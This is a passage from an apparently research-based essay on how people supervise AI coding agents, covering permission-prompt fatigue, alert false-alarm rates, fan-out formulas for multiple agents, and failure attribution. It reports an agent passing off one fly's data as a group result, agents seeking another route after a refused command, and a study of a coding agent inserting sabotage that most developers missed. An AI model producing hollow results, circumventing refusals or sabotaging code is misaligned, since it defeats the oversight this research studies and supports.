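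Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users simply had what they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the mix is the same for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about

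0.09 × 0.32 ≈ 3%

of turns. Whether 3% is high or low depends on how many turns contained an error, which nobody knows.

The comparison has other weaknesses. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have been more trusting from the start. Claude itself sorted the interruptions by reason, and the data cover one company's product.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, short enough for a user to watch. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch for that long, so oversight of these runs depends largely on whether the user opens the record afterwards. People also seem to be less involved in harder work. Among other companies' agents running on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% in the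 most complex ones.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that the freedom they gave their agents varied much more between developers than between development activities. This suggests that supervision is largely a personal habit, which is a problem if some activities are much riskier than others. The data were self-reported, and the developers were recruited through social media and a paid survey site. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, give more weight to the situation. They interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, who said they looked more or less closely depending on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of an action. The two findings can both be true if people start from very different levels of supervision and adjust from there.

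### Prompts that people see but don't read

Users don't choose whether to open a permission prompt, because the agent waits until they answer. Their responses therefore give a good idea of what people do with information they can't avoid.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But the company also paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

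The testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs, so they had little to lose. Those who clicked through prompts quickly would also have reached the fiftieth prompt sooner, which could exaggerate the decline. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so their d′ can't be calculated. Even if real users refused dangerous commands three times as often as these testers did, they would still approve most of them.

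Users treat plans very differently, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan usually comes before the work begins and is easier to understand than a line of code, so objecting takes little effort and is likely to be useful. Some of these rejections must be changes of mind or matters of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors people catch. It does suggest that people read some requests, and that designers should reserve interruptions for those. Many users say they want this too. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts when coding agents ask for input, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

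People who get too many prompts also find ways to avoid them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts. Nearly half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line have written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules permit almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command that begins with "python".

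Salerno and colleagues warn that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. An agent that used those approvals to decide what it could do without asking would then ask less because its user was tired. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority.

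In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because a command that deletes a database or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Heavy users probably both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, so knowing about incidents may not have made them less careful. But the AI Act's rule on automation bias rests on the hope that people who are aware of a risk will check more carefully, and this result doesn't support it.

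### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a fly laboratory

Reading beyond the overview can take a long time. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, cites a system of five agents that had to name the westernmost and easternmost cities where US presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a supervisor would need half an hour to read them.

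Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly, then averages those figures across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with values within the permitted tolerance, and the team at first counted the run as a success.

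When the researchers audited the agent's steps, they found that it had used data from a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Someone had to read the trace to find the fault, because no check of the final number could have revealed it.

For live monitoring, the same researcher showed Passi and Singh a simple plot rather than a log. The agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air at each moment. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so in a plot of the two front legs' positions, one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has already gone wrong, and a biologist can see this at a glance without reading code.

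The plot can't reveal every fault. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame, but the lines still alternate and the program reports no error. The team also doesn't watch its agents continuously, so the plot shows what a live display could include but doesn't test whether people would catch faults with it.

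Steering means shaping the work before the agent starts. The team argued over how much of the method to put into the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper programs. In one small trial the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. The project's supervisor also worried that a very detailed prompt would contain so much of the solution that the test would no longer measure the agent's ability. Ordinary users don't have that problem, but they would have to spell out the method every time, which uses up much of the time saved by delegating.

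This was a single team whose job was to evaluate agents. Its members had time to read a trace and knew how the analysis should go, and even they were satisfied with the one-fly result until they looked further. A biologist who only wants the answer has less reason to look. Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of an output to see the steps that produced it, which should make reading a trace less work. But the Citation design that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested worked in a similar way, and participants using it still missed about half of the wrong answers.

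### Seeing a problem and letting it pass

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming study fixed most of the silent defects they recognised. But finding and fixing defects was their task, they could edit the code themselves, and nobody could overrule them. A supervisor at work may lack one or more of these advantages.

Doubt is one obstacle to acting on what a display shows. A supervisor who sees something odd in unfamiliar work has to decide whether the agent is wrong or they have misunderstood it. The more often the agent is right, the more likely it is that the supervisor has misunderstood. Time pressure also discourages objections, because objecting adds work now to prevent harm that may never happen.

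Even a supervisor who is sure something is wrong may lack the authority to act. Passi and Singh argue that an organisation must say in advance who may halt an agent, revoke its access, order a rerun or contest a result before others rely on it. Otherwise, the supervisor becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

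Correcting the agent may also be awkward. Beck and colleagues found that people objected less when they had to supply the right figure themselves. Refusing one command at a permission prompt doesn't necessarily rule out the approach behind it, and the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest letting users reject either the single action or the whole approach.

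Most of this evidence comes from interviews, surveys and fieldwork, which show that these obstacles exist but not how many errors people miss because of each one. Medical research has much better numbers on false alarms.

### Doctors who override warnings

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software may warn that it interacts badly with another drug or that the patient is allergic to it. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. These systems have been in use for decades, and doctors override their alerts very often. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* counted 7,098 interaction alerts in one hospital, of which doctors overrode 92%. In an emergency department, doctors overrode 64% of 102,887 medication alerts, according to *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*.

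Doctors who often override alerts may be right to do so in most cases. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care practices from 2009 to 2011, of which doctors accepted 40%. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides, eight each from the 62 providers who overrode most often, and judged 338 (68%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks that included heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. Because the sample came from the most frequent overriders, the share of inappropriate overrides among all providers could be quite different.

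The emergency doctors also seem to have used some judgement, overriding 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least severely ill. Junior doctors overrode 64% of alerts and faculty 56%, but the reason for the difference isn't clear from these figures.

Too many unhelpful alerts can weaken this judgement. Alert fatigue is a doctor's declining response to a type of alert after repeated exposure to it. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* notes that it can spread from one type of alert to another, and reports that overrides of allergy alerts at two large medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that overriding can become a habit, so that doctors also miss important alerts. Yet the same paper cites research that associates these systems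 with reductions in medication errors of up to 81% in hospitals. An alert system can be worth having even if doctors dismiss nine out of ten alerts, provided that the alerts they act on are often the ones that matter.

Doctors know the patient and the drug, so they can often dismiss a bad alert in seconds for a good reason. Many supervisors of agents lack comparable knowledge, and when they don't understand an agent's command, they can dismiss an alert about it only out of habit.

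### Why most alerts are false when errors are rare

Even a good warning system produces mostly false alarms if there is little to warn about. Suppose a dashboard flags 80% of an agent's faulty runs and wrongly flags 5% of its correct ones. If p is the share of runs that are faulty, the share of alerts that are genuine is

0.8p / [0.8p + 0.05(1 − p)]

For 10,000 runs, this gives:

| Faulty runs | Genuine alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are genuine | Alerts to read per fault found |
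|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 7.2 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% | 63 |

The warning system is equally accurate in every row, and only the agent has improved. When the agent's error rate is 1%, a supervisor who dismissed every alert unread would be right 86% of the time, which would encourage them to continue, but they would miss all 80 faults the system had found.

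An alert is still useful at that point. A flagged run is 14 times as likely to be faulty as an average one, so flagged runs are the best ones for a supervisor to check. To make half of the alerts genuine at the same error rate, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.8% without catching fewer real faults. That is hard to do by raising the threshold, because a higher threshold normally misses more faults.

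Permission prompts are an extreme case. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the use of Codex inside OpenAI with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Under manual approval, 720 of them would have waited for a person. An automated reviewer approved 713 of those, so if it was right, 99% of the prompts would have been false alarms. With the reviewer in place, only three of the 10,000 actions ended with a question to the user. People are much more likely to read three questions than 720, but they won't see a dangerous action that the reviewer approves by mistake.

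Human reviewers face similar numbers in cybersecurity. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. An agent's alerts may take longer to judge. A reviewer at the bank would have to decide whether an agent's decision to turn down a client was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as time.

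### Liking a display and benefiting from it

Designers often ask test users whether they like a display, partly because asking is much easier than planting errors to see whether users catch them. The answers would be a good substitute for that test if people liked the displays that helped them most.

Studies of coding assistants suggest that people often misjudge whether a tool helps them. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which most participants preferred to work with GitHub Copilot, although it didn't make them faster or more successful. In another study, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. People in a third study wrote less secure code with an AI assistant but were more likely to believe that it was secure. These tools write code, whereas a dashboard displays what an agent has done, so the studies don't show how well people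 judge displays.

Results for displays are mixed. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' unbalanced comparison, the summary participants liked most also had the best results, but they ranked the trace they liked least as the best for checking. Asking people which display is best for checking may therefore be more useful than asking which one they like.

People may also ask for features that they won't use much. When Wu and colleagues asked developers in a survey what would justify giving agents more freedom, more than half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Yet many of the same developers approved actions without looking closely. They may want to be able to inspect an agent after a failure without having to inspect it every day. But a company that built a detailed trace in response to such requests shouldn't expect people to open it often.

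Liking a display probably affects whether people open it, at least when they have a choice. To find out whether liking also predicts how much the display helps, researchers would have to compare each person's rating with how many more planted errors that person catches with the display than without it. This would take a larger sample than most experiments on agent displays have had. With 12 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and with 36 it has to exceed 0.33.

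## Supervising several agents at once

A supervisor with one agent has to decide whether to look at its work. With five agents, the supervisor also has to decide which one to look at while the other four keep running. The added difficulty depends on whether the agents rely on one another.

Independent agents work in parallel on separate tasks. A developer might have one agent repair a login page while another adds an export button to a different program, and a mistake by one doesn't affect the other. In a multi-agent system, the agents' work is connected because they share files, exchange messages or use one another's output. One agent might look up prices, a second add them up and a third write the invoice.

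Suppose five agents each make a serious error in 5% of their runs. If they are independent, 5% of the results are wrong. If they form a chain in which any error ruins the final result and nobody corrects it, the chance of a right result is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so about 23% of the results are wrong. A dashboard that charted each agent's own success rate would show 95% for all five in both cases.

### Triage, switching and lost context

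Supervising several agents creates work that supervising one doesn't, even when the agents are independent. The supervisor has to decide which agent needs attention first and switch between unrelated tasks. Each time they return to an agent, they have to recover the context, such as what they asked for and what the agent has already tried.

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this work. In June 2026 the researchers interviewed 14 people from their own research organisation at Microsoft, all of whom regularly ran several coding agents at once. The interviewees did this mainly to fill the time they would otherwise spend waiting for one agent to finish. Eight of the 14 usually ran three sessions. Personal maximums ranged from three to eight, though one person also described handing small tasks to 20 sessions in the cloud.

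Participants usually turned to an agent for one of four reasons: it had finished, had asked a question, had hit an error, or was taking much longer than expected. Questions and errors needed an immediate response, but people missed these most often. Ten participants had arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance. This made the windows small, and several people watched for a spinning icon to stop. Sometimes they found that an agent had been waiting for them to answer a question that nobody had seen.

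These signals help a supervisor keep agents busy but are much less useful for catching errors. An agent whose work has a silent defect sends only the signal that it has finished, as does an agent whose work is right. A supervisor who triages by these signals ranks agents by how urgently they need a reply, which may have little to do with how likely their work is to be wrong.

Participants also had trouble recovering context. By the time one returned to their first agent, they could no longer remember, or even find, what they had told it. Seven kept text files of decisions and results to help them pick up where they had left off. One of them relied on these files to catch up and said, "I'm not looking at code."

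A supervisor cannot read everything that several agents write. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens per second, while an average adult reads about five. Reading every word would take a supervisor six to nine times as long as one agent takes to write it, and about 19 to 26 times as long with three agents working at once.

Eleven of the 14 participants also tried to keep their agents independent by dividing the work so that no two would touch the same files or outputs. One had learned that when agents overlapped in the same project, reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

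### More tickets, but no more control

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that runs alongside a developer's existing coding agents. Its planning interface works out how tasks depend on one another, warns if two would change the same file, and proposes an order. A logger saves each agent's session at three lengths, from the raw record to a brief summary. A dashboard shows a card for each task, sorted into Done, Running Now and Next. If an agent needs an answer, its card turns yellow, blinks and shows the question. A green card means the agent has reported finishing and the developer should inspect the result.

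In August 2026, 16 people from the company's research and engineering staff tried ParallelPilot. Fifteen called themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. Each had 20 minutes to work on a small dating app and 20 on a small shopping app, using ParallelPilot for one and ordinary GitHub Copilot tools for the other. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing of tool and app. Each app came with six tickets, or written requests for a change. Two involved the same file, two were linked because one depended on the other, and two were independent.

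| Measure (average unless stated) | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Participants who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Minutes spent | 16.3 | 13.8 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Tracking agents took mental effort (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
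| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput rose by 63%, because participants completed about 36% more tickets in about 16% less time. The true gain could be larger, since no participant could complete more than six tickets. The improvements in tickets, throughput, number of agents, noticing and tracking effort remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The ratings for control and for success in redirecting agents did not change significantly (p = 0.41 and p = 0.60), but with 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in either.

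The productivity gains are impressive, but they don't show that anyone caught more errors. Participants did not have to review the code in either condition, and the researchers checked that each completed ticket matched a real change in the program, not that the change was correct. A billing function that ignored refunds might well have counted as a completed ticket, so the number of faulty tickets could also have risen by 36%.

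Some participants may have checked the agents' work less with ParallelPilot. One described "a tendency to just keep going forward", asking fewer follow-up questions and inspecting less deeply. When asked which condition made the agents' output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary tools. Long and colleagues also cite an experiment in which over 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted sabotage, and 94% failed to detect it. Explicit warnings helped, but 56% still accepted the malicious code. There is little reason to expect that participants in the ParallelPilot study would have done much better without reviewing the agents' work.

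The other serious limit is that ParallelPilot combined a plan, a log and a dashboard, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the dashboard. Participants also watched a five-minute video about supervising parallel agents before using ParallelPilot, but not before using the ordinary tools. Planning may have mattered a lot. Participants who reported larger improvements in coordination tended to show larger gains in tickets and throughput, while those who reported larger improvements in monitoring tended to feel more efficient. Long and colleagues call these correlations preliminary. They also cite a study in which parallel coding tools that handled dependencies better were about twice as fast and had a 14% better pass rate.

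Six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first said they later applied what they had learned from it while using the ordinary tools, for instance by asking which tasks would conflict over a file. This would have narrowed the measured difference between the conditions. It also suggests that part of the benefit is a habit people can keep without any display. A cleaner test would give everyone the same plan, give only half of them the dashboard, and plant silent defects in some of the tickets.

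The interviews offer a plausible explanation for why people noticed more without feeling more in control. Two participants said that switching between sessions by hand had forced them to work out what each agent was doing, which helped them remember it. The dashboard saved them this effort but left them less familiar with the work. Another participant called this "giving up my internal representation." The saved effort is worth that loss when an agent only needs a yes or no, but not when the supervisor has to judge whether its whole approach is right.

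### How many agents one person can supervise

Participants expected that in future they would be comfortable supervising about four agents with ParallelPilot, compared with 2.6 without it. Whether four is sensible depends on what the supervisor has to do for each agent.

Robot researchers have had a formula for this since the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, meaning how long a person can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it back on track. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise before some must wait. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, give it as

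fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an AI agent can run unattended for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, one person can supervise 12/4 + 1 = 4 such agents. This number is called the fan-out. While one agent runs, the supervisor has time to spend 4 minutes on each of the other three before the first needs attention again.

Now suppose that 4 minutes is enough to answer the agent's question and glance at its result, but a proper review takes 8 minutes. The fan-out falls to 12/8 + 1 = 2.5, or in practice two agents, or three with some waiting. An employer who timed the glances would conclude that one person can handle four agents, but that person could keep all four running only by never reviewing anything properly.

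Even 2.5 agents is optimistic because, as Nehme and Cummings point out, the formula assumes that robots request help one at a time and get it instantly, and that the operator is never idle while a robot needs attention and always attends to the right one. The formula also leaves the supervisor no spare time. Four agents that each need 4 minutes of attention out of every 16 keep the supervisor busy for all 16. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% limit would reduce the number of agents from 4 to 2.8 in this example, and the estimate of 2.5 to 1.75.

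Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. With 12 minutes of neglect time and some invented waiting times, the formula gives:

| Attention per visit | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
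| 4 minutes | none | 4 |
| 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 3 |
| 8 minutes | none | 2.5 |
| 8 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 |

### Agents that wait unnoticed

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waiting time in an experiment with 12 people, most of them with military or pilot training. Each supervised four simulated drones in two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. The drones mostly flew themselves, but the operators had to reroute them and, in most versions, approve their attacks.

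Waiting for operators to notice a problem accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. This unnoticed waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds of queueing for an operator who was busy elsewhere. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision support that operators had. The 36% reduction was for the most automated version, in which the drones attacked on their own unless the operator vetoed the attack within 30 seconds.

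The best argument for using an activity dashboard with several agents is probably that it helps users notice when an agent needs them. If most waiting comes from not noticing, a blinking yellow card addresses the main cause. ParallelPilot's users' ratings of how well they noticed their agents' needs rose from 3.63 to 6.19, which fits this argument well.

One version of the drone display highlighted future periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended schedule changes to avoid them. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and large queues built up late in the session. Only three people used each version, so the result might reflect differences between the operators. But an agent dashboard full of forecasts and suggestions could easily distract its users in the same way.

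Cues like ParallelPilot's also miss some of the time when an agent needs attention. An agent writing the wrong billing function, for example, triggers no cue until it finishes. Waiting times measured from the cues would leave out this period, so response times could look excellent while defects went unnoticed.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) argues in its abstract that neglect time does not distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long a person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as these two times diverge. In the study, the two most common formulas both overestimated fan-out.

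In the example above, a supervisor who trusts the agent for only 6 minutes instead of 12 can handle 6/4 + 1 = 2.5 agents instead of 4. A supervisor who overtrusts the agent and believes it can run for 24 minutes will calculate a fan-out of 7, but each agent will then spend 12 minutes of every cycle doing work that isn't good enough.

Nehme and Cummings also object that fan-out, with or without waiting time, isn't tied to how well the whole job turns out. It was also designed for identical robots. Someone who moves from a database error to a page layout needs time to change their thinking, and how much time depends on the pair of tasks. If two agents are waiting for help, the supervisor can start with whichever asked first or whichever has the more important task, but the formula doesn't distinguish between these choices.

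### Showing the group or its members

A better display can raise fan-out by making each interaction shorter. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race to search simulated mazes with up to 18 robots. When they reduced the screen resolution so that people had to scroll, the average number of cleverer robots that a person kept moving fell from 5.1 to 4.0. The number of moving robots was a fair measure in those mazes because a moving robot was always getting closer to its goal. The number of running AI agents is a much worse measure, since an agent can spend an hour doing the wrong thing.

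With many robots, a designer also has to choose between showing each one and summarising the group. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared these options using four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group had to find and move to the best of several sites, and a human operator could influence its choice. One display showed all 800 drones as coloured dots. The other showed one icon per group, with four sections whose brightness indicated how many drones were still exploring, favoured a site, had committed to it or were moving there. About once a minute, the researchers asked the operator a question about the situation.

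| Measure | Every drone shown | Group summary |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 65.3% | 89.9% |
| Questions about the current state | 58.6% | 91.7% |
| Questions about what would happen next | 65.5% | 89.9% |
| Average value of the chosen sites (67–100) | 90.3 | 92.1 |

The summary made a large difference to the answers, but people did not choose significantly better sites with it, even though choosing good sites was the purpose of the task. Roundtree and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the summary promoted better performance overall. The display may have had little room to improve the choice because the groups could assess sites and reach a decision largely by themselves.

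The comparison has two weaknesses. The displays came from separate evaluations at different universities, with 28 people analysed from each, so the people and equipment also differed. The questions were also about groups, such as which ones were investigating a certain site. A display that summarises groups is bound to do well on those questions, but it would have been useless for one about a single faulty drone.

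The drones in a group were interchangeable, so a few bad ones made little difference. But an average isn't meaningful for five coding agents with different tasks. If four succeed and one deletes the customer list, a summary that reads "80% successful" is accurate but hides the deletion, which is what the supervisor most needs to know about.

### When one agent's error becomes another's input

In a multi-agent system, the supervisor may not see from any one agent that something has gone wrong. Suppose four agents produce a monthly billing report. The first reads the company's rules and writes a specification, which wrongly states that refunds don't affect the total. The second writes a program that follows the specification. The third writes tests based on the same specification, and the program passes them all. The fourth runs the program and puts the total into a tidy report.

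The total is wrong, even though three of the four agents handled their inputs correctly. A dashboard would show four completed tasks, no errors and a full set of passed tests. A supervisor who compared each agent's output with its input would find nothing wrong with the last three. The third agent appears to provide an independent check, but it started from the same mistake.

Agents' joint results can also be wrong without any single agent being clearly at fault. One example is the counting mismatch between Python and MATLAB in Passi and Singh's fly laboratory. If a different agent worked in each language, each could do its own part correctly and the labels would still be wrong. A display with one tile per agent wouldn't show this error because it would occur in the handover between them.

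Delays also do more harm when agents depend on each other's work. The fan-out formulas treat each robot as independent, so a robot that waits delays only its own work. In the billing example, the other three agents would be held up while the first waited for an answer to a question. If the first agent made a mistake instead of asking, the other three would build on it, and the supervisor would have to discard all of their work once somebody found the mistake. A minute spent checking the specification therefore saves more work than a minute spent checking the report, even if both are equally likely to contain an error.

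Agents soon exchange too many messages for a supervisor to check them all. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents involved in a single incident had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

A dashboard for agents that depend on each other would therefore need to show the connections between them. It could display what each agent received and from whom, and any assumptions that several agents share. When a supervisor finds a faulty result, the dashboard could mark every later result that relied on it. ParallelPilot's planning interface shows some of these connections, but uses them to schedule the work. None of the experiments described here tested whether showing connections helps people catch an error that has spread.

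### Finding the responsible agent and step

When someone discovers that a joint result is wrong, they still have to trace the error to its source, which researchers call failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer real-world questions, many of which required searching the web. Three experts in AI agents read the records and identified the agent and step responsible for each failure.

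The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours identifying the causes of the failures, an average of about 27 minutes of expert time per failure. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to decide which one had caused the failure. If an agent hadn't found a piece of information, they had to visit the same websites to check whether it was there. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own initial judgements and settled these by discussion.

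They also had an easier job than most supervisors, because they knew every run had failed. An interaction time of 27 minutes keeps fan-out low, because the supervisor has time for hardly any other agents.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same task to language models in three ways. A model either received the whole record at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly decided which half of the record contained the mistake. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for identifying the step was right in 14.2%. On records from one carefully designed five-agent system, the best method found the right step in less than 9% of cases.

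A supervisor who followed these suggestions would open the wrong agent's record almost half the time and start at the wrong step about six times in seven. A suggestion could still save time if it narrowed the search, but a dashboard that marked one agent in red as "responsible" would make the suggestion look far more certain than it was. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do considerably better.

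Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" can mean different things. Suppose three agents look up prices, add them up and send an invoice. The first guesses a price, the second could have looked it up but doesn't, and the third sends the invoice with the wrong total.

Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the invoice example, that mistake is the guessed price. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows the same rule and distinguishes this mistake from the final symptom, the wrong total on the invoice, which a person is most likely to notice first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines the failure step as the earliest point after which every possible continuation fails. By that definition, the guess isn't the failure step, because a later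 agent could still have looked up the price. If an invoice can't be withdrawn once sent, the failure step is sending it. *ASCon* (2026) allows for several faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and types of failure, so it could identify both the guess and the missing check.

These answers serve different purposes. A developer who wants to prevent the error should repair the agent that guesses, while a supervisor who wants to catch the next error should know the last moment when this one could have been caught, because the system should stop and ask there. A display that gives only one answer would help one of these people and might mislead the other.

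## Activity displays in human teams and what carries over to AI agents

Companies gave activity displays to human teams long before anyone had to supervise AI agents, and researchers have tested some of these displays on more people than they have most agent displays. One might therefore argue that, because displays help teams and several agents work like a team, displays will also help people oversee agents.

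A display can make team members work harder because others can see what they do, help them coordinate, or let them catch each other's mistakes. A supervisor of agents mainly needs to catch mistakes, but few of the team experiments measured whether people caught them.

### Working harder when others can see

People tend to make less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. It is a particular problem when team members work in different places, because nobody can easily see who is contributing. In *Visualized Automatic Feedback in Virtual Teams*, Glikson, Woolley and colleagues (2019) tested a display meant to reduce social loafing. They randomly assigned 335 business students to 80 teams of three or four strangers in different countries, but technical problems reduced the number of teams to 72.

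Each team completed eight joint tasks, including thinking of uses for a brick, memorising grids of words, solving puzzles and copying text. About half of the teams had a bar across the top of the screen that showed each member's share of the team's typing in real time, with a colour for each member.

Teams with the bar made about 239 more keystrokes than teams without it, which is 16% of the average of 1,468. But the effect depended on who was in the team. Members counted as highly conscientious, meaning self-disciplined and organised, if they scored high on a personality questionnaire.

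| Effect of the bar | Teams with few highly conscientious members | Teams with more of them |
|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes per team | +292 | −29 (not significant) |
| Performance score | +0.35 | −0.20 (not significant) |

Performance scores had a standard deviation of 0.51 across teams, so a gain of 0.35 is large. But across all 72 teams, the correlation between having the bar and performing well was only 0.09, so a company that gave the bar to everyone might see hardly any improvement on average.

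The least active members typed more with the bar than without it (263 keystrokes versus 193), while the most active members typed about as much as before. This pattern fits a reduction in social loafing, but the difference among the least active members was only borderline significant. Keystrokes are a poor measure of effort when the display shows keystrokes, because people can widen their part of the bar by typing anything. In the copying task, more typing leads almost directly to a better score. The study did not record whether anyone found a teammate's error.

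Glikson and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier displays of participation. One showed members their shares of a conversation, which made the most talkative person speak less but did not make the quietest speak more. Another increased the amount of discussion and also increased cooperation among members who worked apart. A third had no effect. Two experiments that made individual contributions identifiable, or gave people feedback on their performance, found no significant reduction in loafing.

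In one of these earlier studies, people who spent more time looking at a participation display took part more in online discussions, and team members' contributions became more equal, but the teams did not perform better. People who are keen on a discussion may both write more and look at the display more, so looking at it may not have caused the extra participation. Viewing time is one of the easiest things for makers of agent dashboards to measure, but this result is a good reason not to treat it as evidence of better work.

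### Gas mechanics and train stewards

Experiments in real workplaces last longer, and the people in them have more to lose. *The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data* (Bernstein and Li, 2026) studied mechanics at an American gas company who repaired leaks and appliances at customers' homes. Sensors and software divided each mechanic's day into productive time, support time such as training or loading the truck, and nonproductive time. Before the study, only supervisors could see the figures.

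The researchers randomly chose four of the company's 11 work centres, with 31 mechanics between them, and let everyone there see a daily scorecard for all mechanics at their centre. The 92 mechanics at the other seven continued to hear about their performance from their supervisors. The experiment lasted about two months.

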